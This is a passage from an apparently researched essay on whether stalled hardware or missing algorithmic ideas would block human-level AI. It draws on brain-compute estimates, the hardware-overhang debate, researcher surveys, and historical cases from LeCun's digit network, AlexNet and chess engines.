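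Carlsmith warned that the evidence was far from conclusive and that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures. He gave the worm *C. elegans* as an example of how little is known. Researchers have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power is unlikely to be the main reason, since the worm has so few neurons. Researchers could not measure well enough how each neuron responds to its inputs.

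The worm supports the view that knowledge is the bottleneck, but it also makes every estimate of the brain's computing power less reliable. If researchers don't know what the worm's 302 neurons are calculating, they can't be sure how much of the activity of the human brain's 100 billion neurons a computer could leave out.

More hardware could make up for some of this ignorance. Chalmers argued that a close enough simulation of a brain would produce AI, which would spare researchers from discovering the brain's algorithms. The computing power required depends on how detailed the simulation has to be. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom: 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for a network of simulated neurons, 10²² for a model of their detailed electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for a model that also includes their chemistry. The last two would take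 ten million and ten billion H100s. If hardware stalled, researchers could not afford these detailed simulations and would depend even more on understanding how the brain works.

### Could a gaming computer be enough?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, starts from Carlsmith's calculation and argues for a lower figure. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, could run at human speed an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

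Byrnes thinks that 10¹⁴ is the better estimate of the number of synapses and that one operation per signal is enough. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, close to the card's 8.3 × 10¹³. He expects the real requirement to be lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods would not have to imitate its cells.

Byrnes compares this with old video games. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011 a programmer needed a computer running a thousand times faster to reproduce its behaviour exactly, but less exact programs had played the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that understanding the brain would save a factor of 100, and admits he gives no justification for the number.

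Memory is a weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. He later raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so most of that information would have to be stored in slower memory elsewhere in the computer. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate. He argues that people use only a small part of what they know at any moment, and he expects programmers to work around a memory shortage.

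Commenters on Byrnes's post challenged the comparison with a graphics card. One wrote that these cards reach their top speed only when they multiply full grids of numbers. Each neuron connects to few others, so most of the numbers in the grid would be zeros, and the card would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to run a model of the brain. Another, an AI chip engineer, calculated that storing a value for every connection would take 68 terabytes, and thought a machine with 960 of Nvidia's A100 chips could do it for perhaps $50 million.

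Byrnes answered that a programmer does not need to reproduce each connection. Even if the commenters are right, their objection rules out only the gaming computer, because AI companies already own far more hardware than the engineer's machine would need.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who also rejects using biology to predict when human-level AI will arrive, has made a much bolder claim. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on an Intel 286, a 1982 chip. He thought humans might manage this on a 1995 home computer after something like a hundred or a thousand years of work.

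Byrnes could find no written argument for these figures. He also doubts that the 286's maximum of 16 megabytes of memory could hold what a person knows. Even if Yudkowsky is right about what is possible, his own timescale gives no reason to expect that researchers will soon manage with old machines.

### Hardware overhang

If the low estimates are right, the world already has a hardware overhang, meaning far more hardware than the best possible software would need. The table shows how large it might be, assuming 1.5 million H100s (the middle of Epoch AI's estimate for production in 2024) running at peak speed with enough memory.

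| Estimate for one mind | FLOP per second | H100s per mind | Minds on 1.5 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 15 million |
| Carlsmith's main estimate | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1.5 million |
| Top of Carlsmith's synapse range | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 15,000 |
| Network of simulated neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Dettmers's estimate | 10²¹ | 1 million | 1 |

In the upper rows, whoever found the missing idea could run thousands or millions of human-level minds on existing chips, even if chip production halted. The shortages of 2026 do not rule out an overhang, because companies need chips for the software they have, which may be far from the best possible.

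People disagree about what this view implies for safety. Sam Altman argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner could make the transition more gradual, because less unused hardware (a smaller "overhang") would have accumulated by then. Byrnes thinks this argument is weak if a gaming computer is enough for AGI, because the overhang would already exist. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes an extreme version of the overhang scenario, in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes writes that such scenarios were common in discussions a decade or two ago, and that Yudkowsky was their best-known advocate.

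### Doubts about larger language models

Most people who now say that AI lacks ideas doubt that larger versions of today's language models will reach human level. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He argues that predicting text is the wrong foundation, and that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan.

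Yudkowsky expressed a similar doubt in a discussion with Richard Ngo, another writer on AI. GPT-3 had not convinced him that the same design would match people if it had 3 × 10¹⁴ connections, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, and was trained on 10¹³ samples. If each sample is one token, training would take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 36 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so nobody is known to have tried it.

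Byrnes thinks that language models already store more facts than any person, but that people are better at working out how to do something unfamiliar. He is confident that an AI of von Neumann's ability needs important new ideas. He is less sure about easier tests of human-level AI, because he thinks a huge language model might pass them by brute force. When he wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspected the forecast was so high because the forecasters had brute force in mind.

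If LeCun is right, more hardware alone will not produce human-level AI. But existing hardware might still not be enough, and stalled hardware could still stop progress, because the missing method might take even more compute than language models do. Learning from video, for instance, means processing far more data than learning from text.

Recent progress does not settle who is right about language models. The systems that people in 2026 argue may have reached human level grew out of language models, which counts against predictions that the approach would stall early. But developers added compute and also changed their training methods, so LeCun's supporters can credit some of the improvement to new ideas.

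### Running a mind and producing one

Estimates based on the brain cover the computation needed to run a human-level AI, but creating one could take vastly more. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took a billion times as much to train. So the world might have enough hardware to run millions of human-level AIs but not enough to create the first one.

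Byrnes replies that the gap is much smaller in people. Growing up to be a competent engineer at age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio for AI could be several hundred million.

The compute required depends heavily on the choice of ratio. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a year of thought takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Twenty times that is about 1/800 of the compute that xAI used to train Grok 4. Three hundred million times that is about 10³¹ FLOP, or nearly 20,000 Grok 4 runs. Frontier training compute would reach that level in about six years if it kept growing fivefold a year. If it stopped growing, better methods would have to make up the whole difference, which would take about nine years if they kept tripling effective compute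 annually. Methods might not keep improving that fast without more compute for experiments.

Jacob Cannell, who disputes many of Yudkowsky's claims about hardware, makes a similar comparison in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He estimates that a human brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in its first thirty years. Grok 4's training used at least 50 times as much compute, yet people still argue about whether any AI matches a human. This is some of the best evidence that ideas are missing, because it suggests that brains learn much more from each operation than AI systems trained with current methods do.

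Cannell thinks the brain's advantage comes partly from its hardware, which can move huge amounts of information in and out of memory. GPUs do this hundreds of times more slowly than they do arithmetic. If he is right, developers might need a different kind of chip as well as better methods.

The comparison with childhood may also leave out most of the work of producing a human mind, because evolution shaped the newborn brain over millions of generations and AI developers might have to repeat some of that search. Byrnes accepts that people inherit some useful design but believes that a small team could find what it needed by trial and error. His case for training on modest hardware depends on that judgement about a system nobody has built.

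Researchers also need compute to find the right method. Byrnes points out that people run many more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones, so a startup or a university group could make the discovery. But the leading companies spend heavily on this search. At OpenAI, for example, final training runs took only a small part of the 2024 spending on research compute, and much of the rest went to experiments. If hardware stopped growing, companies would still have their existing capacity and could continue to search for ideas, but they would have to choose their experiments more carefully.

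## The view that hardware is necessary but not sufficient

The third view is that developers need both a computer powerful enough for a human-level mind and the knowledge of what to run on it. If so, stalled hardware could block human-level AI, but so could a lack of ideas. Writers have made this point in almost the same words for decades while predicting very different outcomes.

### Separate requirements for hardware and software

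In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the two requirements separately. He put the hardware requirement at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, with Moravec's figure at the low end. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about 70 times too slow by the low figure and 70,000 times too slow by the high one. Bostrom concluded, contrary to McCarthy, that AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s, whatever researchers had tried.

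For software, Bostrom favoured copying the way the brain learns. Researchers would need the right learning rules, a suitable starting structure for the network, and sensory input. Cameras and microphones could provide the input, and Bostrom called this part trivial in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*.

Bostrom worried more about the brain's starting structure, because it might depend on a vast amount of inborn wiring. He noted that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than people but lack human-level abstract thought, so a large cortex is not enough. But experiments suggested that the cortex learns most of its organisation. When researchers fed visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. He inferred that researchers might need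 to learn only a few basic principles, and made what he called a wild guess that this would take about fifteen years.

His postscripts to the paper describe a partial test of this view. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain, and Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. That fits the view that hardware is not sufficient, but there are other possible explanations. Moravec's estimate may be too low. Bostrom had also allowed up to ten years for such computing power to reach ordinary AI researchers. And the estimate covers only running a mind, not training one. Blue Gene/L would have needed about 60,000 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4.

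Bostrom also misjudged one of the algorithms he already knew. Backpropagation trains a network by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting that connection accordingly. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. OpenAI later used it to train the 175 billion connections of GPT-3. Better hardware was not the only reason this worked, since new ideas also helped. But people in 1998 could not tell from small networks what the method would do on large computers, and anyone who says today that known methods are not enough faces the same difficulty.

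### Kurzweil and Allen

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is best known for extending hardware trends into the future, but he wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that enough hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability, and that software mattered even more.

Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone was not enough, but he expected the trends that were improving it to deliver the software too. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail and copy its design. He thought scanners would improve exponentially, as computers had, and that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would map the brain from inside. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier accused him of assuming that the software would somehow appear. Kurzweil answered that he had a specific plan, which was to reverse-engineer the brain. Under that plan, a general halt in electronics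 would hold back the scanners as well as the computers.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this part of the argument in a 2011 article. They wrote that running existing software faster would not be enough, and that better software would first require a scientific understanding of human thought, which had barely begun. They also described a "complexity brake", meaning that the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next problem becomes. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both sides at length.

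AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. Developers could get the software by understanding the brain, by duplicating it without fully understanding it, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argued that none of these was likely by 2045. AI Impacts agrees that software is needed but finds too little support for their claims about the speed of progress. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, that does not rule out success by a given date unless somebody can measure both the rate of progress and the amount of work left.

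Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be fairly simple. The genome holds the design, and he estimated that it contains tens of millions of bytes, far too little to specify about 100 trillion connections one by one. Most of the brain must therefore consist of repeated patterns, with learning supplying the rest. This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit is unique, but it does not show that the design is easy to find, since even a short program can be very hard to discover.

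Kurzweil, Allen and Greaves all expected brain science to contribute more to AI than it has. Developers built today's language models mostly by training networks on text, without first working out how people think. Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that understanding was necessary for much more capable software, though they could still prove right in doubting that machines would far exceed human level by 2045. Kurzweil was right that software would improve, but not mainly for the reason he gave.

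### When compute is necessary

Effective compute gives a more exact way to state the argument. A developer can reach a capability when

A × C ≥ R

As before, A is the multiplier for better methods and C is the physical compute. R is the compute that the capability would require with the methods of the starting date, when A was 1. Dividing both sides by A gives C ≥ R / A, so the physical compute required falls whenever methods improve.

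Suppose that training a system would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. That is 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so A × C has to rise 200-fold. If A triples every year and C stays constant, that takes almost five years. If C grows fivefold a year and A stays constant, it takes a little over three. If both grow at these rates, it takes two. In this example, more compute saves time, but developers could reach the 200-fold increase without it if methods kept improving at the same rate.

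The amount of compute that human-level AI needs depends on the methods used, so a claim that it "needs" a certain amount is incomplete unless it names them. Some minimum is necessary whatever the method only if there is a limit to how efficient methods can become. There presumably is, because no method can do a hard task with almost no calculation, but nobody knows how high the limit is. If McCarthy was right that the machines of the 1970s were fast enough, it is very high. Bostrom doubted that any amount of optimisation would bring the requirement much below 10¹⁴ operations per second.

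The formula does not work for methods that will never produce a given ability on any computer. A program that only searches chess positions will not learn French even if it runs a million times faster, so no finite R exists for that task and a different method is needed. LeCun comes close to saying that language models have the same limitation with planning in the physical world. People who expect larger models to succeed think that R is finite and that developers can afford it.

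Even when the formula works, "hardware is necessary" can mean at least four things, and stagnation would affect each differently:

| Claim about human-level AI | Would stagnation prevent the condition from being met? |
|---|---|
| It takes some minimum of compute | No, if developers already have that minimum and the stock of chips does not shrink below it |
| It takes more compute than developers have today | Yes, if their compute stays flat and methods do not improve enough. If only price-performance is flat, they can still buy more |
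| It takes continued growth in compute | Yes, once growth ends. A flat stock ends it for the world as a whole. Flat price-performance leaves it to depend on spending |
| It takes enough compute for research as well as for running the finished system | Not automatically. Existing chips can still run experiments, but there may be too few for the search to succeed |

Almost everyone accepts that human-level AI requires some minimum amount of compute, but stalled hardware would block it only if that minimum is more than developers have or could still buy. In 1998, Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power put the minimum beyond the computers of the day. About a hundred H100s now reach the top of his range at peak speed, so his estimates no longer imply that running a human-level mind takes more hardware than exists, though they leave open whether training one does.

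The claim that compute must keep growing is much stronger. If human-level AI needs ten times today's compute, growth could stop permanently after a tenfold increase. Continued growth would be necessary only if each new ability on the way to human level took more compute than the one before and better methods did not make up the difference.

Compute for research is harder to fit into the formula because A partly depends on C. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the risks of advanced AI, argued that more hardware helps people develop machine intelligence but does not produce it by itself. Cheap, plentiful computing speeds up existing brute-force methods, gives researchers more reason to invent methods that can use it, and lets them test more designs and collect and process larger data sets. If they are right, some of the missing ideas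 would come from people using the additional hardware, so Bostrom's separate estimates of the two requirements leave out part of what hardware contributes.

### What unlimited hardware could do

The claim that hardware is not sufficient could mean that no amount of hardware would produce human-level AI with known methods. A single known method that worked on a large enough computer would refute this version of the claim, and there are at least two candidates.

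The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI-tl, a recipe for an agent that acts to earn as much reward as possible in an environment it does not understand in advance. The agent considers every program up to l bits long and allows each one t steps of calculation before every action. It keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate the reward they will earn. Before each action, it runs the remaining programs and follows the one with the highest estimated reward.

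There are about 2ˡ programs to consider, so the computation needed for each action grows as t × 2ˡ. For programs of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of plain text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. If every atom in the observable universe had been an H100 running at full speed since the Big Bang, together they would have performed fewer than 10¹¹³ operations.

The same calculation limits what Kurzweil's argument about the genome can show. Twenty-five million bytes is a small file, but the number of possible files of that length has about sixty million digits. Researchers could not find the right one by trying them all, so they would need some way to tell which designs were promising.

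AIXI-tl is also weaker evidence than its mathematics makes it seem. Hutter's guarantee compares it only with programs that meet its limits and its standard of proof. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that the ideal version, AIXI, can behave very badly if its designers choose an unsuitable programming language for describing the world. For example, it may expect exploring to be so dangerous that it never explores and never learns otherwise. So even with unlimited hardware, the design may need more work before it produces anything useful.

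Evolution is a more realistic candidate because it has produced human intelligence once. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that animals' nervous systems had performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole of evolution. That is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the compute used to train Grok 4.

An H100 uses about 700 watts. Even if chips became 200 times more efficient than the H100, the limit that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would use as much energy as the world now consumes in roughly half a million years. A completely different kind of computer might need far less. If it worked at Landauer's limit and erased only one bit per operation, the run would use about half a year of the world's energy, but no known machine comes close to that.

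Cotra's estimate could be too low because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which could be enormous if the details matter. It could also be too high, because evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, while engineers could select directly for intelligence and avoid much of the wasted computation.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom also urged caution in 2012, arguing that the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that a large enough simulation of evolution would produce it too. People could only ever find themselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded, so they would see the same history whether it succeeded on nearly every suitable planet or on one in a trillion. If the true figure were one in a million, a developer should expect to need about a million runs, and the compute required would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

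This problem does not affect all of the evidence. Octopuses and crows evolved their skill at solving problems independently of humans, and humans would exist even if those animals had not evolved it. This suggests that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce such skill. It provides little evidence about the origin of nervous systems, which humans, octopuses and crows all inherited from common ancestors, or about the last steps to human intelligence, which only one surviving species took.

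With unlimited hardware, a developer could repeat the simulation until it worked, so bad luck would not matter. The sensible reading of "not sufficient" is therefore that, with known methods, R is higher than any C people can realistically reach. The strength of this claim depends on how much C can still grow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. It suggests that the central question may be whether developers can keep scaling for long enough, rather than whether scaling would work in principle, because money, technology and natural resources would have to grow by many orders of magnitude.

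### What researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers show a good deal of doubt that scale will be enough, but the questions do not match the argument closely.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (online 2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. About 170 people answered, less than a third of those invited. Respondents chose which research approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and they could pick several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. The advances of the following decade came largely from combining the last three, so the answers were not a good guide to what would work.

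The same survey's results depended heavily on who was asked. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers chose whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain in software), while 46% of those from conferences on general AI did.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked more directly about scale. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to van der Weij's forum post in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

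If the 475 respondents were a random sample and all answered the question, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The mix of people who chose to take part is a bigger concern. Academics can rarely afford to train the largest models, so they may know less about what scale can do and have more reason to favour other approaches. People at AI companies may lean the other way. The question also covered all current approaches, not only language models, and respondents had to decide what counted as scaling. Someone who includes new training methods should give a higher probability than someone who imagines only existing methods with more chips.

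The answers are also getting old. The study's panel of 24 experienced researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). None of the respondents had seen the systems that people now argue may have reached human level.

Even an up-to-date version of this poll could not show how many researchers think more hardware is necessary. Someone who believes existing hardware is enough would give the same answer as someone who believes AI needs both more hardware and new ideas. Distinguishing them would require asking what would happen if compute stopped growing.

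The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found "substantial disagreement" about whether developers could reach broadly human-level AI by scaling up training while refining and combining existing techniques. Critics pointed to signs that models rely on memorised patterns, but models sometimes did well on hard reasoning tests whose solutions they could not have memorised.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats the question as open. Besides hardware, the optimists it describes count on enough data, tools for the model to use, and gradual improvements in design. They also expect A in the formula to rise, so they differ from many sceptics mainly over how large and how new the improvements in method have to be.

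The same review describes a stronger form of scepticism, which holds that current systems can neither reach human level nor invent the designs that would. If scaled-up systems can invent those designs, developers could get the missing ideas by adding hardware, and a halt in hardware progress would also slow the search for ideas.

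## How cheaper computation made known algorithms practical

Researchers have often known an algorithm long before they had a machine that could run it well. Around 1950, Alan Turing devised a procedure for playing chess and had to work through it by hand, which took 15 to 30 minutes a move. A modern computer needs less than five milliseconds (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). But the procedure looked only two moves ahead, so a fast computer alone would not have made it a strong player. Cases like this help to separate the gains from cheaper computation from the gains from new ideas.

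The cost of computation can keep a known algorithm out of use in three ways. Researchers may be unable to test it at the scale where it outperforms other algorithms, so they never learn how good it is. They may think it is promising but lack the time or money to train a full system. Or they may have a finished system that costs too much to run.

The first two obstacles held back neural networks for decades. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, a talk to chip engineers, LeCun (2019) titled one slide "The History of Neural Nets is Inextricable from Hardware". In the perceptron, a neural network from the 1950s, each connection was an electrical control turned by a motor.

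### LeCun's digit reader

In 1989, LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small detectors to every part of an image. It had about 9,760 adjustable values, and training it on 7,291 small grey images took three days on a Sun workstation.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022 and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original training. His copy misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. The results are not strictly comparable, because the original images seem to have disappeared and Karpathy had to shrink digits from a later collection, MNIST.

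He then tried methods that had become standard since 1989. He changed how the program measured its errors and adjusted its connections, added slightly shifted copies of the training images, and switched off random neurons during training. He also tested the effect of more data. The table gives the number of misread digits out of 2,007.

| Training images | Original methods | Modern methods |
|---|---|---|
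| 7,291 | 82 | 32 |
| 50,000 | 54 | 24 |

Modern methods alone cut the errors by about 60%, while seven times as much data cut them by about a third. The improved version took almost four times as long to train, which is about 12 days on the 1989 workstation. A researcher with today's knowledge could therefore have made most of this improvement on the hardware of the time, which supports the view that ideas were the bottleneck.

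However, people found those ideas by running many experiments. In 1989, each experiment of this size took days, while Karpathy could try a new setting every few minutes. He also ran out of easy improvements and concluded that much more progress would require a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer. His experiment covers only one small task, and he judged every change on the same test digits, which probably makes the final results look slightly better than they are.

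### Plain backpropagation on graphics cards

By the 2000s, digit recognition researchers had mostly turned to more complicated methods. Plain networks with many layers seemed to work no better than shallow ones. Backpropagation passes a correction signal backwards from the output, and the signal can shrink at every layer until the first layers learn almost nothing.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep networks failed or only needed more training. This was hard to find out on ordinary processors, where a test could take weeks or months. Splitting the work among several computers did not help much, because communication between them was too slow.

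Cireşan and colleagues instead used a graphics card, an Nvidia GTX 280, which ran the training calculations 40 times faster. Their best network had 12 million connections and trained for 114.5 hours, which would have been more than six months at a fortieth of the speed. It misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. The best earlier results were 39 and 40 errors, both from more complex methods.

The experiment shows that the old, plain method, which specialists had largely given up on, was at least about as good as its replacements. It does not show that the method was better, since a difference of four or five digits could easily be luck. Specialists had been unable to see how well the method worked because the decisive test was too slow to run.

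The test depended on varied training images as well as the graphics card. The program rotated, stretched and distorted the images before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same one twice. Without this, a network with 12 million connections could have memorised the 60,000 originals. Software also mattered, because until 2007 anyone who wanted to use a graphics card for other calculations had to write them as drawing operations. Nvidia then released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards.

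Cireşan and colleagues suggested that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". They noted that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. One benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and Karpathy's results suggest the opposite at a smaller scale.

### How long AlexNet would have taken in 1989

Two years later, a much larger convolutional network succeeded with photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the network, now called AlexNet. AlexNet had 60 million connection strengths and learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In a 2012 competition, a version of it left the correct category out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry.

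The network took five to six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. LeCun's workstation provides a rough idea of how long the same training would have taken in 1989. For each image, his network did about 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition. By the rule for counting operations given earlier, each of these costs six operations in training, and the network processed about 168,000 images over 23 passes:

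64,000 × 6 × 168,000 = 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in three days, or about 250,000 FLOP per second

AlexNet's layer sizes imply about 700 million multiplications per image:

700 million × 6 × 1.2 million images = 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for one pass

5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 250,000 = 2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 640 years

One pass through the photographs would have taken about 640 years. If AlexNet had needed only 23 passes, as LeCun's network did, training would have taken about 15,000 years. A programmer might have got more speed out of the workstation, but even with a tenfold gain, training would have taken about 1,500 years.

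More money could have shortened this only in theory. If 15,000 workstations had shared the work perfectly, they would have finished in a year. At $10,000 each, Moravec's price for a slower Sun workstation of the 1980s, they would have cost $150 million. But the connections between computers were too slow for that, and small neural networks gave no reason to expect a result that would justify the expense.

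If price-performance had stopped improving in 1989, researchers could not have trained AlexNet until they found methods that needed thousands of times less computation, or until somebody was willing to spend an enormous sum on an unproven idea.

### Dividing the credit for AlexNet

Faster chips would not have been enough without a large set of labelled images. Earlier sets mostly held tens of thousands. ImageNet's creators collected over 15 million images from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. An annual competition using part of this collection began in 2010.

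Krizhevsky and colleagues also changed the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output. The usual functions level off when the input is large, which slows learning. They used ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative inputs into zero. In a test on a smaller network, ReLU reached the same training error in a sixth of the steps. If ReLU saved as much on AlexNet, each run would have taken about a month with the older functions. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLU.

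Other changes stopped the network from memorising its training data, which researchers call regularisation. The program took random crops of each photograph and their mirror images, which provided 2,048 versions of every picture with almost no extra computation. It also used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons and which Karpathy later added to LeCun's network. Unlike ReLU, which saved computation, dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it was practical only because there was computation to spare.

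For a network of this size, a simple design change reduced the error roughly as much as a second graphics card did. A network with half as many detectors in most layers, small enough for one card, had a five-guess error 1.2 percentage points higher than the two-card network. Rescaling the outputs of neighbouring neurons also reduced the error by 1.2 points.

The contributions depended on one another, so nobody can assign each a percentage of the credit for the whole achievement. Training would have been hopelessly slow without the graphics cards, but without the photographs or regularisation, the extra computing power would mostly have helped the network to memorise. Even so, Krizhevsky and colleagues expected further improvement "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", and they expected both soon.

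### Chess as a measured case

Chess offers better measurements because people can run the same program on different machines and compare the results. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A player rated 100 above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points, and one rated 200 above should score about 76%.

A game-playing program chooses a move by looking ahead. Each extra ply, or turn by one player, multiplies the number of positions it must examine. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four plies ahead requires examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead requires a million.

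In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson tested the value of looking further ahead by having copies of his chess program Belle play one another at different search depths. The copy that looked three plies (moves by either side) ahead scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply copy, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply copy. By the Elo formula, the extra ply was worth about 240 rating points in the first match and 170 in the second. Twenty games is a small sample, but Thompson also found smaller gains at higher ratings in wider tests. The rule of thumb at the time was 100 points for each doubling of speed.

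Later engines show the decline more clearly. In a test of Houdini 3, a program from 2013, each doubling of the number of positions examined per move raised the rating by less than the one before:

| Positions examined per move | Rating gain from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

The value of more hardware depends heavily on how much a program already has. A halt in hardware progress would have badly held back chess programs in 1980 but would hardly affect them now.

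Better software has had an equally large effect. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke ran Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of recent years, with much less computing power than usual. He estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 PC with a 486 processor. IBM needed a special-purpose supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov three years later. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Stockfish 8 examines about 6,000 on a mid-1990s PC. Hippke concluded that modern chess algorithms were worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of at least 100 in computation.

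Moravec attributed the rise of chess programs mainly to faster machines. Hippke's result weakens that explanation, because desktop PCs were fast enough for world-class chess before Deep Blue won. McCarthy's claim that researchers did not know how to program their computers was true of chess in 1994. But programmers developed Stockfish on much faster machines, which let them test each change in far more games than a 1994 PC could have played. If hardware had stopped improving in 1994, people might still have found the same improvements, but it would probably have taken them longer.

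Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow hardware than traditional ones do. Some software progress may therefore consist of learning to use bigger computers. In 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of this in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. He suggested having a new engine and the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer championship each play on both old and new hardware. If the new engine's lead were much larger on new hardware, part of the apparent software progress would be worth little without better machines.

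### Computing power in five fields

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure more broadly how much computing power contributed to performance. They collected records of both for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape) and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power and calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounted for.

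They also checked whether larger increases in computing power from one observation to the next came with larger increases in performance. This is a stricter test because any two things that rise over the same decades will seem related.

| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation accounted for | In the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
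| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

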